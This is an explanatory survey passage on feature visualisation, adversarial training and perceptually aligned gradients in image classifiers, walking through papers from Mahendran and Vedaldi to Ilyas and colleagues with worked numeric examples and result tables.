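Gradient ascent on pixels tends to produce fine, high-frequency patterns, in which brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) offers a tentative explanation. The first layer of an ImageNet network has filters for coarse and fine stripes. Coarse stripes carry more energy in natural photographs, and the five coarsest filters had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five finest.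 A unit in the next layer that uses both probably needs much larger weights on the fine filters. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it changes fine detail the most.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, emphasised network design more. Pooling, which keeps one value from each small neighbourhood, and filters that move several pixels at a time leave a chequerboard pattern in the gradient. They said they did not fully understand the effect, but considered the patterns closely related to adversarial examples. Goodfellow's linear explanation also fits, since the many small changes it describes need not form a visible shape.

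### Adding a preference for ordinary images

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty R from the objective:

x* = arg max [a(x) − R(x)]

Here a is the activation, and R is larger for images that are less like photographs. Researchers call R a regulariser, or a prior, because it encodes what they assume about images before looking at the network.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, developed two such penalties for a related problem, reconstructing an image from the activations Φ₀ that it produced. They started from noise and minimised

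‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖²/‖Φ₀‖² + λ₁ Σ|xᵢ|⁶ + λ₂ Σ[(xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)²]^(β/2)

The first term measures the mismatch in activations. The sixth powers, computed after subtracting the average image, keep pixel values from growing too large. The last term, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Setting β = 1 left isolated spikes in some reconstructions, and raising it to 2 removed them but made edges look washed out.

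Total variation measures differences between neighboring pixels, which an attacker's norm does not. If a row of four pixels, all at 0.5, is changed to (0.55, 0.45, 0.55, 0.45) or to (0.55, 0.55, 0.45, 0.45), both changes have an L2 size of 0.1 and an L-infinity size of 0.05. With β = 2, total variation is 0.03 for the alternating pattern and 0.01 for the single step.

Mahendran and Vedaldi also used the prior to explain an apparent conflict between two findings about SIFT, a hand-designed way of summarising images as numbers. Other researchers had shown that adversarial noise could give any two images nearly identical SIFT summaries, yet reconstructions showed that SIFT retains a lot of information about an image. They argued that the noise has a high-frequency structure that natural images almost never contain. Many different images may therefore share a summary, but few of them look like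 photographs, and the prior steers the search towards those few.

Yosinski and colleagues built the preference into the update itself:

x ← r(x + η·∂a/∂x)

where η is the step size and r makes the image slightly more regular after each step. They tried four versions of r:

- shrinking every pixel value slightly, so that a few extreme pixels don't dominate
- blurring the image every few steps
- setting the pixels with the smallest values to zero
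- setting to zero the pixels that contribute least to the activation, estimated by multiplying each pixel by its gradient

The researchers tested 300 random combinations of settings and chose four by looking at the pictures. The best one shrank pixel values by 0.01% per step and blurred the image every fourth step, but set no pixels to zero. They reported that a person could guess the class from a set of these pictures in nearly every case, but this was also their own judgement, and they had selected the settings because they produced clear pictures.

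Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune also worked on this paper, which revised their 2014 conclusion that networks learn little about the overall structure of objects. Its pictures of beetles had coherent structure across more than 100 pixels, far more than the blurring alone could produce. The researchers suggested that earlier priors may have been too weak to bring out structure that the networks had learned. Both findings can hold, however, because a network may represent the overall shape of a beetle and still be confident about an image that lacks it.

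The software they released with the paper also revealed a robustness problem. When they pointed a webcam at a scene containing none of the 1,000 classes, the output probabilities fluctuated with camera noise. The last three layers were sensitive to such small changes, while detectors for faces and text in earlier layers were much steadier.

### From DeepDream to learned generators

In July 2015 Google released the code for DeepDream, which became popular for filling photographs with eyes and animals. DeepDream starts from a real photograph, as an attack does, but doesn't limit how far the image may change. It maximises the sum of the squared activations in a layer. The gradient of a squared activation is twice the activation times the activation's own gradient, so units that already respond strongly get the most weight. For the three-pixel image with activations 0.7 and 1.1, the weights are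 1.4 and 2.2. A cloud that weakly activates a dog detector becomes steadily more dog-like. Google's 2015 work also introduced two techniques that later visualisations kept: shifting the image slightly between steps and working at several scales.

Another approach uses a second network that has learned what images look like. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) describes a network trained to turn activations back into images. It takes about 5 milliseconds per image and learns its prior from examples instead of using a formula. In 2016 Nguyen and co-workers searched for a code z that maximises a(G(z)), where G is a generator network that turns codes into realistic images. This mostly confines the search to images that G can produce, so the pixel noise largely disappears.

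A realistic picture can still mislead if a unit responds to several kinds of image. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) found that earlier methods tended to blend these kinds into one odd mixture, and they made separate pictures for each kind. They showed eight such pictures for the "grocery store" output unit.

### Random shifts and a different measure of distance

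Olah and colleagues placed these methods on a scale from optimisation with no regulariser, which they say leaves "adversarial examples", to a search through real photographs. Their own method is fairly close to the unregularised end and avoids a learned prior.

It changes the objective from the activation of one image to its average over random alterations T:

maximise E[a(T(x))]

They took 2,560 steps, and before each one they padded the image, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions loses its effect when the image moves, but the outline of an ear still activates an ear detector. The method therefore favors images whose effect on the unit is robust to these small changes.

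Olah and colleagues also changed the direction of each step. An image can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies, its Fourier representation. They adjusted the strengths of these waves, rescaled so that coarse and fine waves had equal energy, and separated the colour channels in a similar way. The best-scoring image stays the same, but the search takes a different route towards it, because the steepest direction depends on how distance is measured. For the three-pixel score, the steepest direction under the L2 norm is the gradient itself, (3, 3, −4). Under the L-infinity norm it is (1, 1, −1), the direction used by the fast gradient sign method. For photographs, the article shows that L-infinity steps strengthen high frequencies and steps in the rescaled Fourier space weaken them. The choice of norm, which security researchers use to limit how much an attacker can change an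 image, therefore also affects whether a visualisation looks like noise.

Olah and colleagues were unsure whether the Fourier step only speeds up the search or also acts as a hidden regulariser. With all other regularisers off, it still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns, but the ordinary search also kept improving as they gave it exponentially more steps. Goodfellow handled the review of their article, a small but direct link between the two lines of research.

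*Direct Ascent Synthesis*, part of Stanislav Fort's work on images built at several resolutions, takes the change of coordinates further. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) treats an image as a sum of layers, from a single block of colour to a full grid of 224 by 224 pixels, and optimises them all together:

x = tanh(Σᵣ Pᵣ)

Here Pᵣ is the layer at resolution r, enlarged to full size, and tanh keeps the pixel values within range. The objective uses several CLIP models, which score how well an image matches a text, and several altered copies of the image. Since the models were not trained to generate images, recognizable results suggest that they encode more about how objects look than fooling images had implied.

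The effect arises partly because a coarse layer's gradient is the sum of the gradients of all the pixels it covers, so broad changes add up while alternating ones cancel. Leaving out tanh, suppose the three-pixel image has one shared brightness layer plus a layer of separate pixels. If the score gradient is (3, 3, −4), the shared layer's gradient is 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. A step on both layers then moves the pixels in the direction (5, 5, −2), which is more uniform than the original gradient. The images produced this way had about the same distribution of energy across frequencies as natural photographs, although the objective contained no penalty to enforce it.

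Smoothness makes an image look natural, which is as useful for hiding an attack as it is for visualisation. Ghiasi's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Robustness and Understandability of Deep Models*, presents both a visualisation method based on random alterations and an attack on certified defences, which guarantee mathematically that no change below a stated size will alter the label. The attack makes a perturbation that is large by the usual norms but smooth and hard to notice. The attacked network then gives a wrong label with a strong certificate.

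### Whether the prior draws the picture

If an optimised image looks like a dog only after a researcher has added enough assumptions about how photographs look, the dog may come from those assumptions. Olah and colleagues raised this worry about learned priors, such as a generator trained on photographs. A generator makes the most realistic pictures, but it can be unclear which parts come from it and which from the network under study. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) says that hand-made regularisers may introduce biases too. It proposes a method based on a model of natural images, which is a more principled prior but still a prior.

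Simple priors are much easier to defend, because a blur or a random shift contains no information about dogs and so can't be the source of a snout. Real photographs have a weakness too, since a unit that responds strongly to pictures of dogs on grass might be detecting the dogs or the grass. Optimisation from noise should add grass only if grass raises the activation. Olah and colleagues' main reason for using optimisation was that it separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause.

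Simple priors are still used. *SALVE* (2025) applies a size penalty, total variation and random alterations to features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few learned directions. Training a network against attacks is an alternative, because its gradients then give clearer pictures even with little regularisation.

The defence still leaves open whether people understand a unit better after seeing such an image. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) collects researchers' hopes for these images, from Erhan's wish to understand the functions a network learns to later claims about what each neuron detects. Until 2020, much of the evidence was how the images looked.

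### Testing the pictures on people

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) reports a controlled test in which participants saw reference images for a unit and then picked which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82 ± 4% of the time when the references were images made by Olah's method, and 92 ± 2% of the time when the references were natural photographs that strongly or weakly activated the unit. Guessing would give 50%. Participants were also faster and more confident with the natural photographs.

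So the synthetic images conveyed something about a unit, but photographs conveyed more. The task favoured photographs somewhat, since the reference photographs and the test images came from the same dataset. The test images also came from the extremes of each unit's range, which made the choice easier than it would have been with typical photographs.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) describes a larger experiment on the claim that optimisation isolates causes, which the earlier test didn't address. It involved 323 crowdsourced participants, two experts (the study's first two authors) and more than 12,000 trials. The researchers covered part of a photograph and asked which of two versions a machine would "favour", meaning which would activate the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit detects dogs and not grass should predict that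 covering the dog changes the activation more. Each participant saw only one kind of reference image, so researchers can add other visualisation methods to the comparison later.

*Mechanistic Interpretability*, from the Robust Machine Learning group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarises the group's psychophysics work. In two large-scale experiments, feature visualisation gave people no more information than simple baselines. Larger vision models did not have more interpretable units, and some may have had less interpretable ones. The group has also built accurate networks whose visualisations are almost arbitrary, so a clear visualisation may have little to do with how a network processes real images.

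## Why training against attacks makes gradients and visualisations easier to read

Goodfellow and colleagues noticed in 2014 that training a network on adversarial examples had made its weights easier to interpret. From 2017, a stronger form of this training let other researchers investigate the effect's extent and cause.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of robust training as one formula:

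min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, (x, y) an image with its label, L the loss, and E the average over the data. S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, such as those that change no pixel by more than ε. The inner maximum represents the attack, which chooses the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimum represents training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low under that attack. If S contains only the zero perturbation, the formula describes ordinary training.

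In one training step on the three-pixel network, the image (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) is an A, and the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.05. Both units stay active within those limits, so the worst perturbation is the one the fast gradient sign method gave, (−0.05, −0.05, +0.05). It lowers the score from 0.2 to −0.3 and raises the loss from 0.60 to 0.85. Training then computes the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked image, where the activations are 0.5 and 1.2. We update only the last layer to keep the arithmetic short. With a step size of 0.1, its weights change from (2, −1) to (2.03, −0.93) and its constant from −0.1 to −0.04. The attacked image now scores −0.15 and the original 0.35. The next step needs a new attack because the weights have changed.

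Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly in a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent from a random starting point near the image. To test this attack, they restarted it 100,000 times around each of several test images. The runs ended at widely separated perturbations, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to do much better, though they conceded that isolated perturbations with much higher loss might exist. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks stayed more than 89% accurate on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. On both datasets, robust training needed larger networks than ordinary training does.

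The formula never mentions readability, but it does act on the input gradient. When ε is small, the inner maximum is close to

L + ε·‖∇ₓL‖₁

which is the ordinary loss plus ε times the summed sizes of the gradient's entries. For the three-pixel image that gives 0.60 + 0.05 × (1.35 + 1.35 + 1.80) ≈ 0.82, against a true value of 0.85. Under an L2 limit, the gradient's length takes the place of the sum. Adversarial training therefore penalises sensitivity to any pixel unless the sensitivity pays for itself in accuracy.

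### Gradients that people can recognise

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared the input gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks on digits, small colour photographs and a subset of ImageNet. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise. The adversarially trained networks' gradients followed the edges and outlines of the object, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping extreme values. Researchers now call these perceptually aligned gradients. Tsipras and colleagues described their experiments as "only exploratory", and they showed examples without collecting ratings from viewers.

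They also ran the attack far past the limit used in training, allowing perturbations of L2 size 40 on the ImageNet subset, where the training limit was 1. With an ordinary network, the result still looked like a noisy copy of the original photograph, but with a robust network it often looked like an animal of another class. This is also evidence against gradient masking, because following a masked gradient would not produce a recognisable animal.

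A linear classifier for handwritten 5s and 7s shows part of the mechanism. Against an attacker who may change every pixel by ε, the classifier's margin shrinks by ε times the sum of its absolute weights, so a pixel is worth weighting only if its average correlation with the label exceeds roughly ε. Tsipras and colleagues found that ordinary training gave weight even to pixels with almost no correlation, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a threshold. The remaining weights mark the strokes that distinguish the digits.

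### The cost in accuracy

The same paper measured what robustness cost on CIFAR-10. Each row below compares an ordinary network with one trained against the stated L-infinity limit.

| Limit per pixel | Ordinary network, clean images | Ordinary network, attacked | Robust network, clean images | Robust network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.20% | 0.99% | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 92.20% | 0.08% | 86.54% | 57.79% |
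| 8/255 | 92.20% | 0.00% | 79.57% | 41.93% |

Mixing clean images into the training recovered some of the lost accuracy but reduced robustness by a roughly similar amount. With very little training data, adversarial training could instead raise ordinary accuracy, most clearly on MNIST.

Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial task to show that the conflict between accuracy and robustness can be unavoidable. The label is +1 or −1. One strong input equals the label with probability 0.95 and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other inputs is random noise with standard deviation 1, shifted slightly towards the label. Suppose there are 10,000 of these weak inputs and the shift is 0.03. Their average then has a mean of 0.03 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who moves every input away from the label by 0.06, twice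 the shift, changes that mean to −0.03, and the average is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. The attack barely changes the strong input, which has size 1, but that input is right only 95% of the time.

They proved that on this task any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 1 − δ has an accuracy of at most

δ·p/(1 − p) = 19δ

under attack. An accuracy of 99% therefore allows at most 19% under attack, and more data doesn't help. The theorem holds for a task built so that no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. It doesn't establish that photographs have the same structure, although the CIFAR-10 figures are what one would expect if they did. Tsipras and colleagues called the weak inputs non-robust features, an idea that soon became an explanation of adversarial examples themselves.

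A related pattern appears among networks designed for accuracy alone, without training for robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 ImageNet classifiers and finds that smaller perturbations tend to fool the more accurate ones. On the fitted curve for L-infinity perturbations, going from 70% to 80% accuracy roughly halves the change an attacker needs.

### Inverting a network without a prior

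Mahendran and Vedaldi had needed penalties on unnatural images to reconstruct a photograph from its activations. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, dropped the penalties and changed the network. They took the activations R of the last layer before the class scores, started from one image x₁ and looked for the change δ that would match the activations of another image x₂:

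minimise ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂

With an ordinary network, the search found an image that still looked like x₁ but had almost the same activations as x₂, though the two pictures looked nothing alike to a person. With a robust network, the result resembled x₂, even when the search began from noise or x₂ belonged to a class missing from the training data. When the search could change the pixels of x₁ only slightly, it could still match x₂'s activations closely in the ordinary network. A close match in the robust network required pixel changes far larger than the perturbations used in training, which suggests that the training had changed the network well beyond the neighbourhood of each photograph.

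Adversarial training also improved feature visualisation. Engstrom and colleagues maximised the activation of single units with plain gradient steps, without blurring, random shifts or a learned generator. Pictures from the robust network contained recognisable patterns such as stripes or red limbs, and a given unit produced the same pattern from different starting images. Test photographs that strongly activated the unit also contained that pattern. Starting from a photograph and stopping the search early added stripes to it and left the rest intact.

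This partly answers the worry that the picture comes from a regulariser. The assumption is now part of the training, and it is only that small changes should not matter, which contains no information about stripes. But the pictures show a different network, so even a clear one is weak evidence about what the ordinary network has learned. On ImageNet, the robust ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer design) classified 57.90% of clean images correctly, against 76.13% for the ordinary version. Under attack, with an L2 limit of 3, the figures were 35.16% and 0.13%.

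### One classifier as an image generator

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the targeted attack to generate images. For a class such as "goldfish", they sampled a blurry starting image from a normal distribution fitted to that class's photographs, then ran projected gradient descent towards the label within a large L2 limit. The classifier they used to generate ImageNet images was only 45% accurate.

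Santurkar and colleagues scored their generated images with two metrics. The Inception Score is higher when a separate classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across the set. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Their ImageNet images had an Inception Score of 259.0, above the 233.1 of BigGAN, then a leading image generator, but a much worse Fréchet Inception Distance, at 36.0 against 7.4. They explained that the images are in effect adversarial examples, which transfer to other classifiers, so a score based on a classifier's confidence overstates their quality. On CIFAR-10, even their Inception Score was below BigGAN's, at 7.5 against 9.22.

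The same procedure filled in missing patches, sharpened small images and turned horses into zebras. Its sharpened images scored only slightly better than simple interpolation on the usual pixel measure (21.53 against 21.30). The procedure didn't work properly on the animals when the classifier was trained to separate horses from zebras under an L-infinity limit. The researchers linked this failure to networks relying on backgrounds when a task is too easy.

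Later researchers used a dedicated generator to produce most of the image and a robust classifier's gradients to guide it. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), the generator is a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture through many small corrections. The robust classifier's gradient steers these corrections towards the chosen class, and the resulting pictures were better than those made with an ordinary classifier's gradient.

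### Distance and alignment in a linear model

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, asked why robustness and readability should go together at all, and found a case in which they are the same quantity. Take a linear classifier with weights z and no constant term, which answers according to the sign of ⟨x, z⟩. Its input gradient is z everywhere. A perturbation e changes the score by ⟨e, z⟩, and to reach the boundary this has to cancel ⟨x, z⟩. Since ⟨e, z⟩ can't exceed ‖e‖·‖z‖ in size, the perturbation must have a length of at least |⟨x, z⟩|/‖z‖, and a perturbation that points along z needs no more. The distance ρ from x to the decision boundary is therefore

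ρ(x) = |⟨x, z⟩| / ‖z‖ = ‖x‖·|cos(x, z)|

The cosine measures how closely the gradient's direction matches the image's. For images of a given length, a classifier is most robust exactly when its gradient looks like the image, up to sign and scale.

Suppose a linear classifier receives the input x = (3, 0). With weights (1, 0), the score is 3, the distance from x to the decision boundary is 3, and the cosine between x and the weights is 1. With weights (1, 5), the score is still 3, but the weights have length √26 ≈ 5.10, so the distance drops to 0.59 and the cosine to 0.20. The second weight contributes nothing to the score because the second input is zero. In this example, that weight makes the classifier easier to attack by bringing the boundary closer, and it also adds noise to the saliency map by making an empty pixel look like the most important one.

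Etmann and colleagues extended the result to networks. If every unit either passes on a weighted sum or outputs zero, and no layer adds a constant, the score still equals ⟨x, ∇ₓg⟩. If layers do add constants, the score equals this inner product plus a remainder. For the three-pixel image, the inner product of the pixels and the gradient (3, 3, −4) is 1.5 + 1.2 − 2.4 = 0.3, and the constant −0.1 brings the score to 0.2. The gradient has length 5.83, so the boundary is 0.2/5.83 = 0.034 away, while the alignment, |⟨x, ∇ₓg⟩|/‖∇ₓg‖, is 0.051. The cosine is 0.06, so the gradient is almost at right angles to the image.

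The remainder from the constants and a mismatch between gradients both weaken the link in real networks. The distance to the boundary depends on the gap between the winning score and its nearest rival, but a saliency map usually shows the gradient of the winning score alone, which can point in a different direction from the gradient of the gap. The distance computed from the gradient is also only an estimate if the network is far from linear between the image and the boundary, although on both datasets it tracked the distances found by a strong attack.

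For their experiments, Etmann and colleagues made networks robust without adversarial training. They used double backpropagation, a method from 1992 that adds a penalty on the input gradient:

L + λ·‖∇ₓL‖²

A larger λ makes a network more robust. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and retrained an ImageNet network at several values of λ, with 1,000 test images for each. Median alignment rose with median robustness on ImageNet, and on MNIST it rose and then levelled off. For individual images, alignment and robustness were closely correlated on MNIST but not visibly correlated on ImageNet. The theory thus explains why a robust ImageNet network has better-aligned gradients overall, but it can't be used to identify which photographs the network classifies robustly.

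Part of the rise on ImageNet probably came from the penalty making the networks more linear. The alignment term's share of Etmann's upper bound on robustness grew from below 0.55 to almost 0.85 as λ increased. Alignment is also an imprecise measure of readability. It changes with how the pixels are encoded, and a gradient identical to the photograph would have perfect cosine similarity with it, even though it would mark the background as strongly as the object.

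### Training for readable gradients

If robustness makes gradients more readable, training for readable gradients might also make networks more robust. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, had already penalised the input gradient for both purposes. Their networks resisted adversarial examples made to fool all the other networks in the study. Examples made against the penalised networks also fooled the others, and human raters found the resulting mistakes more reasonable. However, resisting transferred examples, which are made against a different network, is a fairly easy test. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 64% accuracy against transferred attacks but only 46% against direct ones. The penalty also makes gradients both smaller and more readable, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

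Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tried to separate them. They minimised

L − λ_d·cos(J, I) + λ_m·‖J‖

where J is the gradient of the correct class's score and I a target saliency map for that image. The last term keeps the gradient small, and the middle one turns it towards the target. The targets came from an adversarially trained network, either as plain gradients or smoothed by averaging the gradients of 50 noisy copies of the image. As controls, the researchers took targets from an ordinary network and also used robust targets with their pixels randomly rearranged. Some of the CIFAR-10 results were:

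| Training | Clean images | Attacked, L2 80/255 | Attacked, L-infinity 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.00% | 11.84% | 0.74% |
| Penalty on the gradients of all class scores, no target | 85.41% | 58.96% | 32.27% |
| Smoothed target from an ordinary network | 84.39% | 53.84% | 28.00% |
| Smoothed robust target, pixels rearranged | 85.70% | 58.20% | 29.19% |
| Plain robust target | 85.39% | 62.45% | 39.93% |
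| Smoothed robust target | 85.69% | 63.71% | 46.64% |
| Adversarial training, L2 80/255 | 90.34% | 75.14% | 59.43% |

Under the L-infinity attack, a meaningless target raised accuracy from 0.74% to 29.19%, and restoring the pixels to their places raised it to 46.64%. So roughly three-fifths of the gain came from smaller gradients and the rest from what the maps depicted. On MNIST, Noack and colleagues rearranged between 10% and 100% of the pixels. Robustness fell steadily as they rearranged more, even though the gradients also shrank, so gradient size can't be the whole explanation.

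A map's content is not quite the same as its readability. The useful maps all came from a network that was already robust, and a student that copies that network's gradients may become robust too, whether or not a person can read them. Targets from an ordinary network did no better than rearranged ones. The improvement from smoothing is the best evidence that readability itself helps, since both kinds of target came from the same robust network, but the improvement nearly vanished or reversed when that network had been trained against larger perturbations. Noack and colleagues did not offer the method as a defence, because it needs a robust network to begin with.

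Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) took up the same question in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* According to *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), their work shows that promoting aligned gradients directly can increase robustness. Training for either one therefore seems to improve the other, though adversarial training remained well ahead in the CIFAR-10 comparison above.

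### Competing explanations

Tsipras, Engstrom and their co-authors explain the effect through human perception. People ignore tiny pixel changes, and a network trained to ignore them too has to rely on features closer to the ones people use. This explanation predicts that the benefit depends on training against perturbations that people ignore. For photographs, perturbations with a small norm are a fair approximation of these. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), a review, reports that robust features in other kinds of data often fail to match patterns that people can perceive, which fits the prediction.

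But "closer to human perception" may be too broad a description. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared networks' robustness with their scores on many benchmarks of similarity to human vision. The six benchmarks most strongly correlated with robust accuracy all measured selectivity for texture, so the resemblance is much narrower than the recognisable animals might suggest.

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) instead base their explanation on the structure of the data. Photographs occupy a thin region, often called the image manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. They argue that gradients look meaningful when they lie along the part of this manifold that carries information about the task, and that robustness to changes that lead off the manifold keeps them there. According to *MAGIC* (2022), Kim and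 colleagues had earlier conjectured that adversarial training holds gradients closer to the manifold.

The two-input example shows how this could happen. Suppose the second input is zero in every real example. Ordinary training then never changes the second weight, because the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is proportional to the second input. If the weight starts at 5, it stays at 5. In adversarial training, the attacker makes the second input nonzero, so training pushes the weight towards zero. The gradient turns from (1, 5) towards (1, 0), which is the direction in which real examples vary. The same example satisfies Etmann's formula, so the geometric and off-manifold accounts are compatible. The off-manifold account also explains why ordinary training leaves the noise in place, and it implies that a network could have readable gradients without resisting every kind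 of small change.

Both of these accounts treat adversarial training as one of several ways to get readable gradients, and other robust designs support that. Goodfellow had observed that attacks on radial basis function networks, which were resistant without special training, produced digits resembling the target class. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does. When their training uses a loss based on optimal transport, a theory of moving one distribution onto another, the gradient points towards the closest real example of a different class. A network also doesn't need full robustness, since the classifier in *MAGIC*, trained against only small perturbations, had structured gradients and kept high accuracy.

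*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) limits what the manifold account can explain. It examines the whole set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, which in ordinary networks includes the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues. The researchers compared the main directions of variation in this set with those in natural images. The match was no better than chance for ordinary networks and only slightly better for the most robust ones. Even when a gradient follows the image manifold at a real photograph, the network can still confidently label vast numbers of inputs that look like nothing recognisable.

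### Whether a readable gradient is a faithful one

An input gradient is exact only for the effect of very small changes to the input. The noisy gradient of an ordinary network is correct in this sense, because the noise it shows is what an attacker adds to change the label. A clearer map from a robust network therefore explains that network, not the ordinary one.

A saliency map can also be clear but uninformative. As *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) recounts, Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that the gradients of ordinary classifiers can change arbitrarily without affecting loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same function h(x) to every class score changes the gradient of each score by ∇h, but leaves the probabilities the same for every image because they depend only on differences between scores. A suitable h could make the saliency map show a clear outline of a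 dog even if the network uses only the grass to classify the image.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* presents robust classifiers as resistant to such manipulation because their training loss depends on the gradient. This argument applies to the gradient of the loss, which the attack follows, but not to the gradient map of a single class score, because adding h to every score leaves the loss under attack unchanged too. The gradient of the difference between two scores avoids this problem because h cancels out. Etmann and colleagues also considered score differences more meaningful.

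Changing an image along the gradient until the difference is visible is a harder test of the gradient than looking at it. Tsipras and colleagues did this with large perturbations, and Santurkar and colleagues did it with pictures of horses. The horse pictures revealed that the classifier relied on the background, which its designers had not intended. People judging gradient maps by how natural they look would have favoured maps that highlight the animal over maps that highlight the background.

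Privacy attacks are another test of gradients, because they succeed only if the gradient carries real information. In a model inversion attack, the attacker uses a face recognition network's gradients to reconstruct the face of a person in its training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* reports that more robust networks generally gave gradients with more recognisable structure, and that the gradients of adversarially trained networks traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. Earlier work that it describes found that networks were easier to invert when their gradients lay closer to the image manifold. The readable structure is therefore partly a record of the data. These results don't show whether the network bases its answer on the eyes or the outline, which has to be tested by changing those parts of the picture.

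Outside images, adversarial training can reduce both readability and faithfulness. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* cites cases in which it led to behaviour that people could not explain and to explanations that matched the model less closely.

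## The dispute over whether adversarial examples are bugs or features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, May 2019) proposed that photographs contain patterns that predict the label well but fail under a small attack, and argued that attacks succeed by changing these patterns. The same MIT group had already built an artificial task with such patterns (Tsipras and colleagues). Earlier researchers had mostly blamed adversarial examples on the high dimension of images or accidents of a limited training set, and had expected the weakness to disappear as classifiers improved.

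### Useful, robust and non-robust features

In this dispute, a feature is any function that takes an image and returns a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the data. For example, a feature might measure how furry an animal is. Researchers who study superposition use the word to mean a unit or direction inside a network, but a feature in this dispute need not correspond to either.

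With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful if

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ

for some positive ρ. It is γ-robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

E[ inf_{δ ∈ Δ(x)} y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Here Δ(x) is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, and "inf" gives the worst case over that set. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0.

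The artificial task has one feature of each kind. The first is a strong input that matches the label 95% of the time, so its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. An attacker who moves every input by 0.06 reduces that only to 0.84. The second is the average of the 10,000 weak inputs, which has a mean of 0.03 on the label's side of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01 within each class. Its standard deviation over both classes is √(0.03² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.0316, and dividing by this gives a usefulness of 0.03/0.0316 ≈ 0.95. The same attack moves the mean to −0.03 and the usefulness to −0.95. Ordinary training favours the average because it is more useful when there is no attack, but training against the attacker favours the strong input.

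### A training set filtered through a robust network

Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, to filter them. They applied the search that Engstrom and colleagues used to invert robust networks to the whole dataset. For each training image, they changed a second, randomly chosen one until the network's activations for it matched those for the first, and stored the result with the first image's label. Because the second image was chosen at random, whatever remains of it is unrelated to that label. The researchers had to assume that the search changes only features the robust network uses. If so, only those features should still predict the label.

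They trained a new network on these images without attacking it during training. As a control, they built a second dataset using the activations of an ordinary network. All accuracies below are for the original CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training | Clean images | Attacked, L2 0.25 | Attacked, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
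| Ordinary, images built with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images built with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row was never trained on attacked images, yet it correctly classified nearly half of them under the smaller limit. Lengthening the attacks to as many as 2,500 steps lowered this accuracy by no more than another 2%. The training procedure was the same as in the first row, so the data must be responsible for much of the difference. The network was still much less robust than one trained adversarially, and later researchers returned to this gap.

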